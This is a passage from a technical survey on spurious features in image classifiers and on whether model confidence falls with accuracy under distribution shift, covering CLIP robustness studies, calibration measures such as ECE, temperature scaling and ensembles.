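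Theory suggests that collecting more sources of data helps only if they differ in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study data from several environments, such as hospitals, where the spurious features vary and the reliable ones don't. In one of their models, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

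where d is the number of features, k the number of reliable dimensions, |𝓔| the number of environments, and γ a measure of how much the spurious features differ between them. Doubling the number of hospitals halves the requirement, while doubling the differences between them divides it by four. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data determine the right answer but no fast algorithm can find it, provided that a related problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases and don't show that photographs are like this.

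### CLIP and unusual backgrounds

Web-scale models don't have a small training set with known groups, and test sets built around the errors of ImageNet models may miss the cues that web-scale models use. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced CounterAnimal to test CLIP models. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CounterAnimal contains iNaturalist photographs of 45 kinds of animal that are also ImageNet classes. One part shows each animal in its typical surroundings and the other in less common ones, such as grass for polar bears.

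The project website for *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* reports clear drops in accuracy on the uncommon backgrounds for CLIP models trained on either OpenAI's or LAION's images, and finds that ImageNet models were more robust. In the final version of the paper, Wang and colleagues add that larger models and better training data reduced the problem, and argue from theory that CLIP's training objective gives no extra protection against spurious features.

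The dispute concerns how the backgrounds were chosen. *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), a set of notes on the paper, says the easy group has common backgrounds on which CLIP is right, while the hard group has plausible but less common ones on which it tends to fail. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that a drop in accuracy between groups chosen by accuracy doesn't prove that a model relies on the background. For example, the polar bears photographed on grass might also be further away, dirtier or partly hidden. It adds that a model can't be assumed to rely on the animal just because its accuracy is high.

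Selection can even create a gap when the background has no effect. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% on each of ten backgrounds, with 50 photographs per background. Its measured accuracy on the best and worst backgrounds will differ by about 20 points on average, purely by chance. Other CLIP models probably misclassify many of the same photographs, so they would show part of the gap too. An ImageNet model makes somewhat different errors and would show less of it, just as AlexNet beat ResNet-50 on the pictures filtered using ResNet-50.

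CounterAnimal shows that CLIP models share failures that ImageNet models have to a lesser degree. Attributing those failures to backgrounds would require images of the same animal on different backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* takes a step in this direction by testing 18 versions of CLIP on COVAR, a dataset of controlled variants.

Other evidence confirms that backgrounds affect CLIP, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Waterbirds is a useful test because its makers chose the backgrounds without using CLIP. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Roder and Schweighofer report a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for zero-shot CLIP. The two results may differ because of the model version or the wording of the class names, since few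 captions on the web contain the word "landbird".

The ranking of CLIP and ImageNet models also depends on the test. *From What to How* (2025) measured how well models separate pictures of a class from pictures that contain only a cue linked to it. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, the opposite of the result on CounterAnimal. CLIP did much worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the picture contained misleading text. The test included 50 spurious features already known from ImageNet, which may have favoured CLIP, much as CounterAnimal's selection favoured ImageNet models.

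### Misleading cues in questions about pictures

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious features in multimodal language models without guessing them in advance. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o then suggested which errors came from a misleading cue, and human annotators accepted 194 of them. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to answer "rainy" even though the picture shows sunshine.

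For each accepted question, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept a question if accuracy differed by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 questions.

With only ten pictures per condition, a model that was 80% accurate with or without the cue would still show a gap of 30 points by luck about 8% of the time. With three models making independent errors, about 43 of the 194 questions would pass by luck. Since 124 passed, luck can't explain most of them, but some may not involve a real effect.

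| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Other questions from the same benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models tested, which date from 2023 to 2025, scored below random guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o's low score is mostly due to the selection, because every question began as one of its errors. The other models made many of the same errors, which is more informative. The last column is an imperfect control because its questions are different and may be easier for other reasons. The paired pictures used for selection are better evidence that the cue itself changed the answers.

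Telling GPT-4o to look out for spurious features raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, about the level of random guessing. Training had a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated pictures with misleading cues, its accuracy on cues it hadn't seen in training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by about 14 points. As with random backgrounds in ImageNet-9, a model that learned to rely less on such cues lost some of the benefit they usually provide.

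### Traces of the camera

Some spurious features are invisible to people. Camera settings, sharpening and JPEG compression leave slight patterns in the pixels, and these can correlate with the subject of a picture. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) found that web photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

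They tested separately whether a network's features contain such traces and whether the traces interfere with recognition. To test the first, they used a linear probe to predict, for example, the camera's maker from the features. The probe did substantially better than chance on networks trained on ImageNet.

To measure interference, they classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours among labelled pictures. In one condition, pictures of the right class had the same compression as the test picture, and pictures of all other classes had a different compression. In the other, pictures of the wrong classes had the matching compression. If accuracy differs between the two conditions, compression affects which pictures the network treats as similar. Networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, where compression and class are more closely linked than in ImageNet-1K, were more sensitive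 to compression on both tests.

Those two training sets also differ in other ways, so Stojnić and colleagues created a link between compression and class themselves. They defined 22 kinds of JPEG compression, assigned one to each ImageNet class, and varied how often a picture received the kind assigned to its class. With no link, a trained ResNet-50's features contained almost no information about compression. As the link grew stronger, they contained more, and compression interfered more with recognition. The features also became more informative about resizing and the camera's maker, which the researchers hadn't linked to the classes. This is good evidence that links in the training data cause the sensitivity.

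Presence and interference did not always rise together. In CLIP-style networks trained on 6.4 million captioned pictures, strengthening the link between camera settings and subject in the training data consistently increased interference, but the effect on how well the settings could be predicted from the features was less clear.

Blurring pictures, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale during training greatly reduced both kinds of sensitivity. The traces can also be useful, because networks that preserve fine pixel patterns are often good at detecting AI-generated images.

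These results do not show that camera traces explain much of the accuracy that ImageNet models lose on familiar benchmarks. The natural link between compression and class in ImageNet-1k is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the controlled experiment, strong links noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but weak ones did not. The risk is greater where one class comes mainly from one device, for example when a hospital sends its most serious cases to a particular scanner.

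## Whether confidence falls when accuracy falls

A classifier's mistakes on unfamiliar images do less harm if its confidence falls along with its accuracy, because people and other programs can then treat its answers with more caution. Let g be average confidence minus accuracy, so that a positive g means overconfidence. If a shift lowers accuracy by Δacc and average confidence by Δconf, then

$$g_{\mathrm{shifted}} = g_{\mathrm{ordinary}} + \Delta_{\mathrm{acc}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{conf}}$$

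A calibrated model that loses 20 points of accuracy and 15 points of confidence becomes overconfident by 5 points. The ratio Δconf/Δacc is 1 if both fall by the same amount and 0 if confidence doesn't change. A calibration score on the shifted images isn't enough to determine this ratio, because the score also depends on how over- or underconfident the model was before the shift.

### Overconfident networks in 2017

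In 2005, neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found that the networks in use by 2017 were no longer well calibrated. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

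The usual training loss helps explain this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class, so the loss is 0.105 for a right answer at 90% confidence and 0.010 for one at 99%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by raising its confidence. On new images, some of those confident answers are wrong, and the loss on them is high. Giving the right class a probability of 1% instead of 10% doubles the loss from 2.3 to 4.6.

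In one training run, the loss on test images rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was getting better at classifying and worse at estimating probabilities. Guo and colleagues also found that ECE grew with a network's depth and width. ECE was higher with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and with a weaker penalty on large weights. They didn't claim that these changes caused the general decline in calibration.

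### Calibration on ImageNet-A

Calibration is awkward to measure on ImageNet-A because Hendrycks and colleagues chose pictures that the networks used for filtering got wrong. With zero accuracy on the set, each of those networks has an ECE equal to its average confidence. Other networks make many of the same errors, so a high calibration error on this set partly reflects the selection.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored calibration with a root-mean-square version of ECE, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. They also computed the area under the response rate accuracy curve (AURRA), which is a network's accuracy on its most confident answers, averaged over all possible response rates. The response rate is the share of images the network answers. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, used both measures on networks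 pretrained on about a billion Instagram images.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | RMS calibration error | AURRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 10.2% | 54.5 points | 12.3% |
| Same network, Instagram pretraining | 45.4% | 26.8 points | 66.3% |
| Largest network, Instagram pretraining | 61.0% | 17.6 points | 82.4% |

Calibration improved greatly, but these figures don't show that the Instagram networks became less confident. The difference between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the RMS error, so the first network's average confidence was at most 64.7%, and the largest network's was between 43.4% and 78.6%. Both could have had an average confidence of 62%, in which case the whole improvement would come from more right answers at the same confidence.

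Error ranking does improve, as measured by AURRA. For a network with accuracy a, AURRA would equal a if confidence ranked answers at random and a(1 − ln a) if it ranked them perfectly. For the first network these limits are 10.2% and 33.5%, so its score of 12.3% is only 9% of the way from the lower to the upper. The same architecture with Instagram pretraining gets 58% of the way, and the largest network 71%. Without the extra data, high confidence on ImageNet-A was almost no indication of whether an answer was right.

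### Better calibration in newer architectures

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether the pattern from 2017 still held. They measured 180 models from 16 families on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet or the networks of 2017. The best were Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, which split a picture into patches and process them without convolutions. Zero-shot CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy.

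Calibration got worse on corrupted images, as Ovadia and colleagues had reported in 2019, but more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs. Under severe corruption, however, the larger models were usually better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling had removed their average over- or underconfidence.

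The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a ResNet-based family, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, a small model had an ECE of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points on ordinary photographs, and a larger one had 2.72, 3.11 and 2.36. They suspect that architecture matters more, but this is unconfirmed because the families also differed in training.

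On the shifted sets, accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated across models. Some of that correlation is built into the measure. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model with 90% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 10 points, while one with 30% accuracy can be overconfident by up to 70. A more accurate model has less room for overconfidence, even if its confidence scores are no better at indicating which predictions might be wrong.

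### How ECE can mislead

The measured ECE also depends on the number of bins, and the size of this effect depends on accuracy. With few pictures in a bin, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by chance, and ECE counts that difference as miscalibration whichever way it goes. For a bin with $n_i$ pictures, Minderer and colleagues show that the squared gap is on average too large by

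$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A, C]\bigr)$$

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. The first term is largest when accuracy is near 50%. The last term reduces the bias for models whose confidence is higher on their right answers.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives nearly the same confidence to all of 10,000 pictures, the size of ImageNet-V2. Its true ECE is zero. With equal numbers of pictures in each bin, the measured ECE would on average be:

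| Accuracy | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 90% | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

The more accurate of two perfectly calibrated models looks better calibrated. In a comparison of BiT models after temperature scaling, ECE rose with classification error for some numbers of bins and fell with it for others.

Wide bins cause the opposite problem by letting errors cancel. If a model is 10 points overconfident on half the pictures in a bin and 10 points underconfident on the other half, the bin shows no error. Results for a whole test set can likewise hide poor calibration on one group of patients or one species. It therefore helps to report results for each group separately and to include a score that needs no bins. Minderer and colleagues checked their conclusions with two such scores, the Brier score and the loss function used in training, averaged over the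 test pictures. Both scores mostly track accuracy, so the researchers also compared how far each model's score was from the value expected from its accuracy. The relations between model families stayed much the same.

### Networks that start underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the trend of 2021 had not continued. They compared three older networks (ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and Swin, another transformer) with three from about 2022: ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and the transformers BEiT and EVA. The newer networks were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but had clearly higher calibration errors. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for the Vision Transformer.

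The newer networks were underconfident, and this held with 25 or 50 bins as well as the 15 used in the main results. Hekler and colleagues don't identify the cause. All three newer networks were pretrained on a large extension of ImageNet, but only one of the older ones was. The two groups also differed in architecture and training methods, and six networks are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

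The difference between the groups was just as clear under shift. Hekler and colleagues used 19 kinds of corruption at five severities, making 95 corrupted test sets. As severity rose, the older networks' ECE rose and the newer networks' ECE fell, though both groups lost accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, the older networks' calibration became far worse, while the newer networks' ECE stayed fairly stable, with ConvNeXt's falling slightly.

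ECE can fall under shift because two errors cancel, even if a network's confidence does not respond to the shift. If ConvNeXt is underconfident throughout its confidence range, its average confidence on ordinary photographs is about 86.2 − 9.4 = 76.8%. The table compares two hypothetical models. The first has these averages, and the shift lowers its accuracy by 9.4 points without changing its confidence. The second starts out calibrated and loses the same amount of accuracy, and its confidence falls by more than half that amount.

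| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary confidence | Shifted accuracy | Shifted confidence | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident, no reaction | 86.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 76.8% | −9.4 | 0 |
| Calibrated, partial reaction | 86.2% | 86.2% | 76.8% | 80.8% | 0 | +4.0 |

The first model has a lower ECE than the second on shifted images, and a lower ECE than it had before the shift, even though its confidence contains no information about the shift. If its accuracy fell another 20 points, it would be 20 points overconfident. Hekler and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy and so partly offset the initial underconfidence.

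Cancellation explains only part of ConvNeXt's result. Models with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs lose eight to ten points on ImageNet-V2. If ConvNeXt lost nine and its ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points while it stayed underconfident, its average confidence must have fallen by roughly five to seven points. On ImageNet-A it was still underconfident, with nearly the same ECE as on ordinary photographs, so its confidence must have fallen about as far as its accuracy. This is good evidence that confidence responded to the shift in one network. EVA and BEiT moved closer to calibration or became slightly overconfident, so cancellation probably matters more for them.

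### When recalibration makes things worse

Underconfidence on ordinary photographs is easy to correct. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on a tenth of the ImageNet validation set, which reduced ECE from 9.4 to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and from 3.8 to 2.1 for the Vision Transformer. It barely changed Swin's ECE. Two more flexible methods, which fit a curve from raw to corrected confidence, worked even better on ordinary photographs.

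But the same correction can worsen calibration when the pictures change. Recalibrating the first model in the table adds 9.4 points of confidence, which makes it calibrated on ordinary pictures but 9.4 points overconfident on the shifted ones, where its confidence had matched its accuracy. Something similar happened to EVA. Compared with no correction, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 points at corruption severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5. The other three methods also worsened its calibration at both levels.

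Recalibration made EVA's calibration worse even on ImageNet-V2. It helped ConvNeXt there but raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer improved on both sets because they had been overconfident and recalibration lowered their confidence. Under severe shift, the recalibrated newer networks still had lower ECE than the recalibrated older ones. A newer network is therefore still a good choice, but users should check whether recalibration helps on images like their own.

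### The pattern disappears on medical images

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained versions of ResNet, the Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical tasks: breast ultrasound (780 images), skin lesions (10,015), chest X-rays of children (5,586) and scans of the retina (109,309). The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. Minderer and colleagues had suspected the reverse about architecture.

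Hekler and colleagues also applied 15 corruptions to the skin images, including some that occur in clinics, such as black corners or printed characters. This time ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt kept the highest accuracy and lowest ECE under corruption, and BEiT lost least from its starting point. They conclude that ECE fell on ImageNet-C because of extensive pretraining on similar pictures, not because of the architectures. The skin-image results are consistent with that explanation, but they didn't vary the pretraining to test it.

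Some of these results are based on few images. Even if all 780 ultrasound images had been in the test set, 15 bins would hold an average of 52 images each. A perfectly calibrated model with 85% accuracy would then have an ECE of about four percentage points by chance.

### Unseen subtypes

Su and colleagues examined whether confidence falls when a photograph is not visibly damaged, as a blurred one is, but shows an unfamiliar subtype of a known class, such as a new kind of bear. They trained networks to predict broad classes such as "bear" or "fungus", using only some of the subtypes in each class, and tested them on the others.

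ImageNet-25 has 25 broad classes, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 held back. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 come from BREEDS, a benchmark that groups ImageNet classes into broader ones. Each of their classes has two subtypes in training and two that are unseen. For iNaturalist-25, the networks had to predict the taxonomic order of species absent from training. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on each dataset.

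| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen | AUROC for errors, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 | 93.1% → 78.3% |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 | 92.8% → 74.8% |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 | 91.7% → 75.7% |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 | 89.5% → 84.6% |

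On ImageNet-25, accuracy fell by 30.3 points and confidence by about 11. The choice of bins does not explain the increase in ECE. Using bins with equal numbers of images changed the increase by at most 0.7 points, and the Brier score, which does not use bins, got worse for all 22 combinations of dataset and architecture.

Confidence was too high on average, and the AUROC column shows that it also became less reliable for identifying which individual answers were wrong.

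Of the five architectures tested, the Vision Transformer had the largest increase in ECE on ImageNet-25 (25.4 points) and Living-17 (28.0 points). Minderer and colleagues had found this architecture among the best calibrated, but their models were pretrained on large datasets. The one in this comparison was trained from scratch and was less accurate than the ResNet-50 even on seen subtypes, at 84.1% on ImageNet-25. The architecture alone therefore doesn't ensure good calibration.

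### The same accuracy loss from corruption

To test whether confidence reacts weakly to any loss of accuracy, Su and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to pictures of the seen subtypes. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find the one at which the ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on the unseen subtypes. They averaged the fall in confidence over all corruptions that could cause that large a loss, which was 14 of the 15 on ImageNet-25 but only three on iNaturalist-25.

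| Dataset | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 18.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Living-17 | 19.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 23.1 points | 16.2 points |
| iNaturalist-25 | 8.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Average | 17.3 points | 9.9 points |

The direction was the same on all four datasets. The corrupted pictures were copies of the clean ones, so only image quality changed. Under corruption, too, confidence fell less than accuracy. The average accuracy loss was about 28.5 points, so a network that was calibrated before the shift would have become about 11 points overconfident on corrupted pictures and nearly 19 points overconfident on unseen subtypes.

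### Which subtypes cause the trouble

The averages hide very large differences between classes. The ImageNet-25 training set has 117 subtypes of dog but only three of big cat. On unseen dog subtypes, the ResNet-50 was 96.0% accurate, with an ECE of 2.2 points. On big cats, its accuracy fell from 96.0% on the training subtypes to 5.3% on unseen ones, barely above the 4% expected from random guessing. Its confidence on the unseen big cats was still about 86%, giving an ECE of 80.6 points. Many of these errors may be confusions with "cat", which is also one of the 25 classes.

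Across the 25 classes, overconfidence on unseen subtypes was lower where training had covered more subtypes (rank correlation −0.82). Su and colleagues tested this by varying the number of training subtypes per class while keeping the number of images fixed. Increasing the number from one to four raised accuracy on unseen subtypes from 26.1% to 45.8% and lowered ECE from 32.5 to 25.8 points.

A more varied training set therefore reduces overconfidence, apparently by raising accuracy rather than by making the network more cautious. ECE in these experiments is close to confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence on unseen subtypes must have risen from about 59% to 72%, while accuracy rose even more.

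Temperature scaling on seen subtypes lowered the ResNet-50's ECE on unseen subtypes of ImageNet-25 only from 21.7 to 17.8 points. Fitting the temperature to the unseen subtypes, which nobody could do in practice, lowered ECE on them to between 2 and 5 points across the datasets. But it made the network underconfident on seen subtypes, where ECE rose to about 10 points.

### What pretraining changes

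All these networks were trained from scratch, which few people would do today. In a control experiment on ImageNet-25, Su and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained only a new classifier for the broad classes.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25 | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on unseen subtypes | 30.3 points | 28.0 points |
| Confidence lost on unseen subtypes | 11.2 points | 14.5 points |
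| Increase in ECE | 19.2 points | 12.8 points |
| Δconf/Δacc for unseen subtypes | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Δconf/Δacc for corruption | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Pretraining made confidence react more to unseen subtypes, though the network still became much more overconfident on them. It also removed most of the difference between the two shifts. The ratio for corruption fell from 0.76 to 0.56, almost the same as the 0.52 for unseen subtypes. (The matched comparison implies a ratio nearer 0.6 for the network trained from scratch, so Su and colleagues must have calculated the 0.76 somewhat differently.)

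This weakens the claim that networks lose confidence on damaged images but not on new subtypes. The claim holds for the networks trained from scratch, but in the one pretrained network tested, confidence fell about half as much as accuracy in both cases. Web-scale models have not yet been tested for this. Their training data probably includes most subtypes of dog or bear, so a fair test would need subtypes that are rare on the web.

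### Clouds and sensor noise in satellite images

Visible damage to an image doesn't guarantee lower confidence either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities to four sets of satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 frozen image encoders, each with a linear classifier on top. With clouds, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. Almost every model became more overconfident as the damage increased.

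At cloud severity 3, the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 40 points, and those pretrained on ordinary photographs had 24. Average accuracy was 34% and nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, so average confidence was still around two thirds. Sensor noise at severity 3 was worse, cutting average accuracy to 15% and leaving seven of the 16 encoders with an ECE above 60 points. Motion blur did much less damage to both accuracy and calibration.

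On clean images, ECE had been almost identical for the two kinds of pretraining, at 3.4 points for satellite encoders and 3.8 for the others, so a clean test would not have revealed the difference. Lehmann and colleagues compared the encoders' rankings on clean and damaged images using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The τ between clean images and cloud severity 3 was 0.07 for calibration, compared with 0.39 for accuracy. With only 16 encoders these values are imprecise, but agreement declined with severity for all three kinds of damage.

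That seems to contradict Minderer and colleagues, who found that the best-calibrated models on ordinary photographs were also among the best on shifted ones. They tested a much wider range of models, from AlexNet to large transformers, and large differences between models are more likely to persist under a shift. The satellite encoders were nearly tied on clean images, so small changes could change their ranking.

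Lehmann and colleagues also investigated why the satellite encoders were more overconfident. These encoders' internal features changed less when an image was damaged, though their accuracy fell just as much. A classifier that receives nearly the same features as before will produce nearly the same confidence. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders that also differ in architecture, size and augmentation. One of them, Panopticon, had equally stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

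### Which shifts lower confidence

The ratio Δconf/Δacc puts these results on one scale. The figures for ImageNet-V2 and clouds are estimates from the published accuracies and calibration errors.

| Shift | Model | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | ConvNeXt, pretrained | about 9 | 5 to 7 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Corruption, average of four datasets | ResNet-50, from scratch | 28.5 | 17.3 | 0.6 |
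| Unseen subtypes, average of four datasets | ResNet-50, from scratch | 28.5 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| Unseen subtypes, ImageNet-25 | ResNet-50, pretrained | 28.0 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Clouds, severity 3 | 16 frozen encoders | 50 | 13 to 21 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

Confidence fell in every row, but always by less than accuracy. Relative to accuracy, it fell most for re-collected photographs and artificial corruption, and least for heavy cloud and for subtypes that a network trained from scratch had never seen. ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A, with a ratio near 1, is the only case here in which confidence fell almost as much as accuracy.

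The models differ from row to row, so the table isn't a ranking of the shifts. Only the second and third rows compare two shifts on the same networks at the same loss of accuracy. Each ratio also averages over a whole test set. The ResNet-50's confidence fell by 11 points on unseen subtypes of ImageNet-25, but it stayed at about 86% for the big cats, where almost every answer was wrong.

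## Correcting confidence during and after training

Researchers have tried to correct a network's confidence by rescaling its scores after training, changing the loss it trains on, averaging several networks, or returning a set of classes instead of one. All of these can work well on images like those used to fit the correction. Results on shifted images vary widely, and some of the gains come from making the network less confident on all images, including familiar ones.

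### Dividing the scores by one number

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the earlier picture with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
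| 5 | 45.1% | 30.2% | 24.7% |

The answer is "cat" at every temperature, so accuracy can't change. The order of a set of pictures by confidence barely changes either.

To choose T, one takes held-out labelled images and minimises the average of −log p for the true class. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k p_k(x_i; T)\, z_{i,k}$$

which means that the true classes have, on average, the logits that the rescaled probabilities predict. Suppose a network gives every held-out image the logits 4, 2 and 1 for some three classes. If the top class is right for 63% of the images, the second for 23% and the third for 14%, the best temperature is 2.

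Now suppose the images become harder, so that the three classes are right for 45%, 30% and 25% of them, but the logits stay the same. The best temperature is now 5. A user who fitted T on ordinary images still has T = 2, which makes the network 63% confident when it is only 45% accurate. T = 2 would still be right if the logits had moved closer together by the right amount, but the fitting procedure doesn't ensure that they do.

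Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean images, and the average ECE of the satellite encoders at cloud severity 3 rose slightly, from 40.0 to 40.3 points. In other tests, the same kind of correction partly helped on Su and colleagues' unseen subtypes but worsened calibration for the underconfident EVA network under heavy corruption.

### The 2019 comparison

The study that set the terms for this subject is by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test images, made with 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. Besides an uncorrected network and temperature scaling, they compared these methods:

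- An ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starts.
- Dropout randomly switches off parts of one network at test time and averages 128 such predictions.
- Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight, then averages predictions over samples from those ranges.

They also tried dropout and variational inference on the last layer alone. Variational inference for a whole network proved too hard to get working on ImageNet. The table gives ECE in percentage points at the quartiles of the corrupted test sets.

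| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 3.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 6.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling removed only about 30% of the median error. On CIFAR-10, its error was lower than the ensemble's at the 25th percentile (2.2 points compared with 3.1) but much higher at the 75th (18.0 compared with 11.0). A good score on ordinary images was therefore weak evidence of good calibration under heavy corruption.

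Dropout's low ECE makes it look better than it is, since its median Brier score on ImageNet was 0.754, slightly worse than the uncorrected network's 0.733. The ensemble had the best Brier score too, at 0.667. Its advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone, because when Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks, calibration under medium and heavy corruption didn't improve. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one, with five times the computation of running a single network.

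The study trained its networks from scratch and tested them on artificially corrupted images, so its results are only a starting point for understanding current models. Even within the study, the ranking of methods varied, and variational inference did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose three networks look at the same unfamiliar picture.

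| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Network 2 | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Network 3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 56.7% | 37.0% | 6.3% |

The networks' own confidences average 81.7%, but the ensemble's confidence is 56.7%, because network 2's vote for "dog" counts against "cat". In general, for M networks,

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

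and the two sides are equal only if some class is a top choice of every network. Averaging can therefore never raise confidence above the members' average.

Networks with different random starts mostly agree on familiar images, because the training data largely determine their predictions, so averaging those predictions lowers confidence only slightly. The networks are freer to differ on unfamiliar images, and averaging lowers confidence more. A fixed temperature can't respond to shift in this way. Averaging fails when all the networks have learned the same spurious feature and make the same mistake, as many did on ImageNet-A.

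### Training losses and corrections across 420 models

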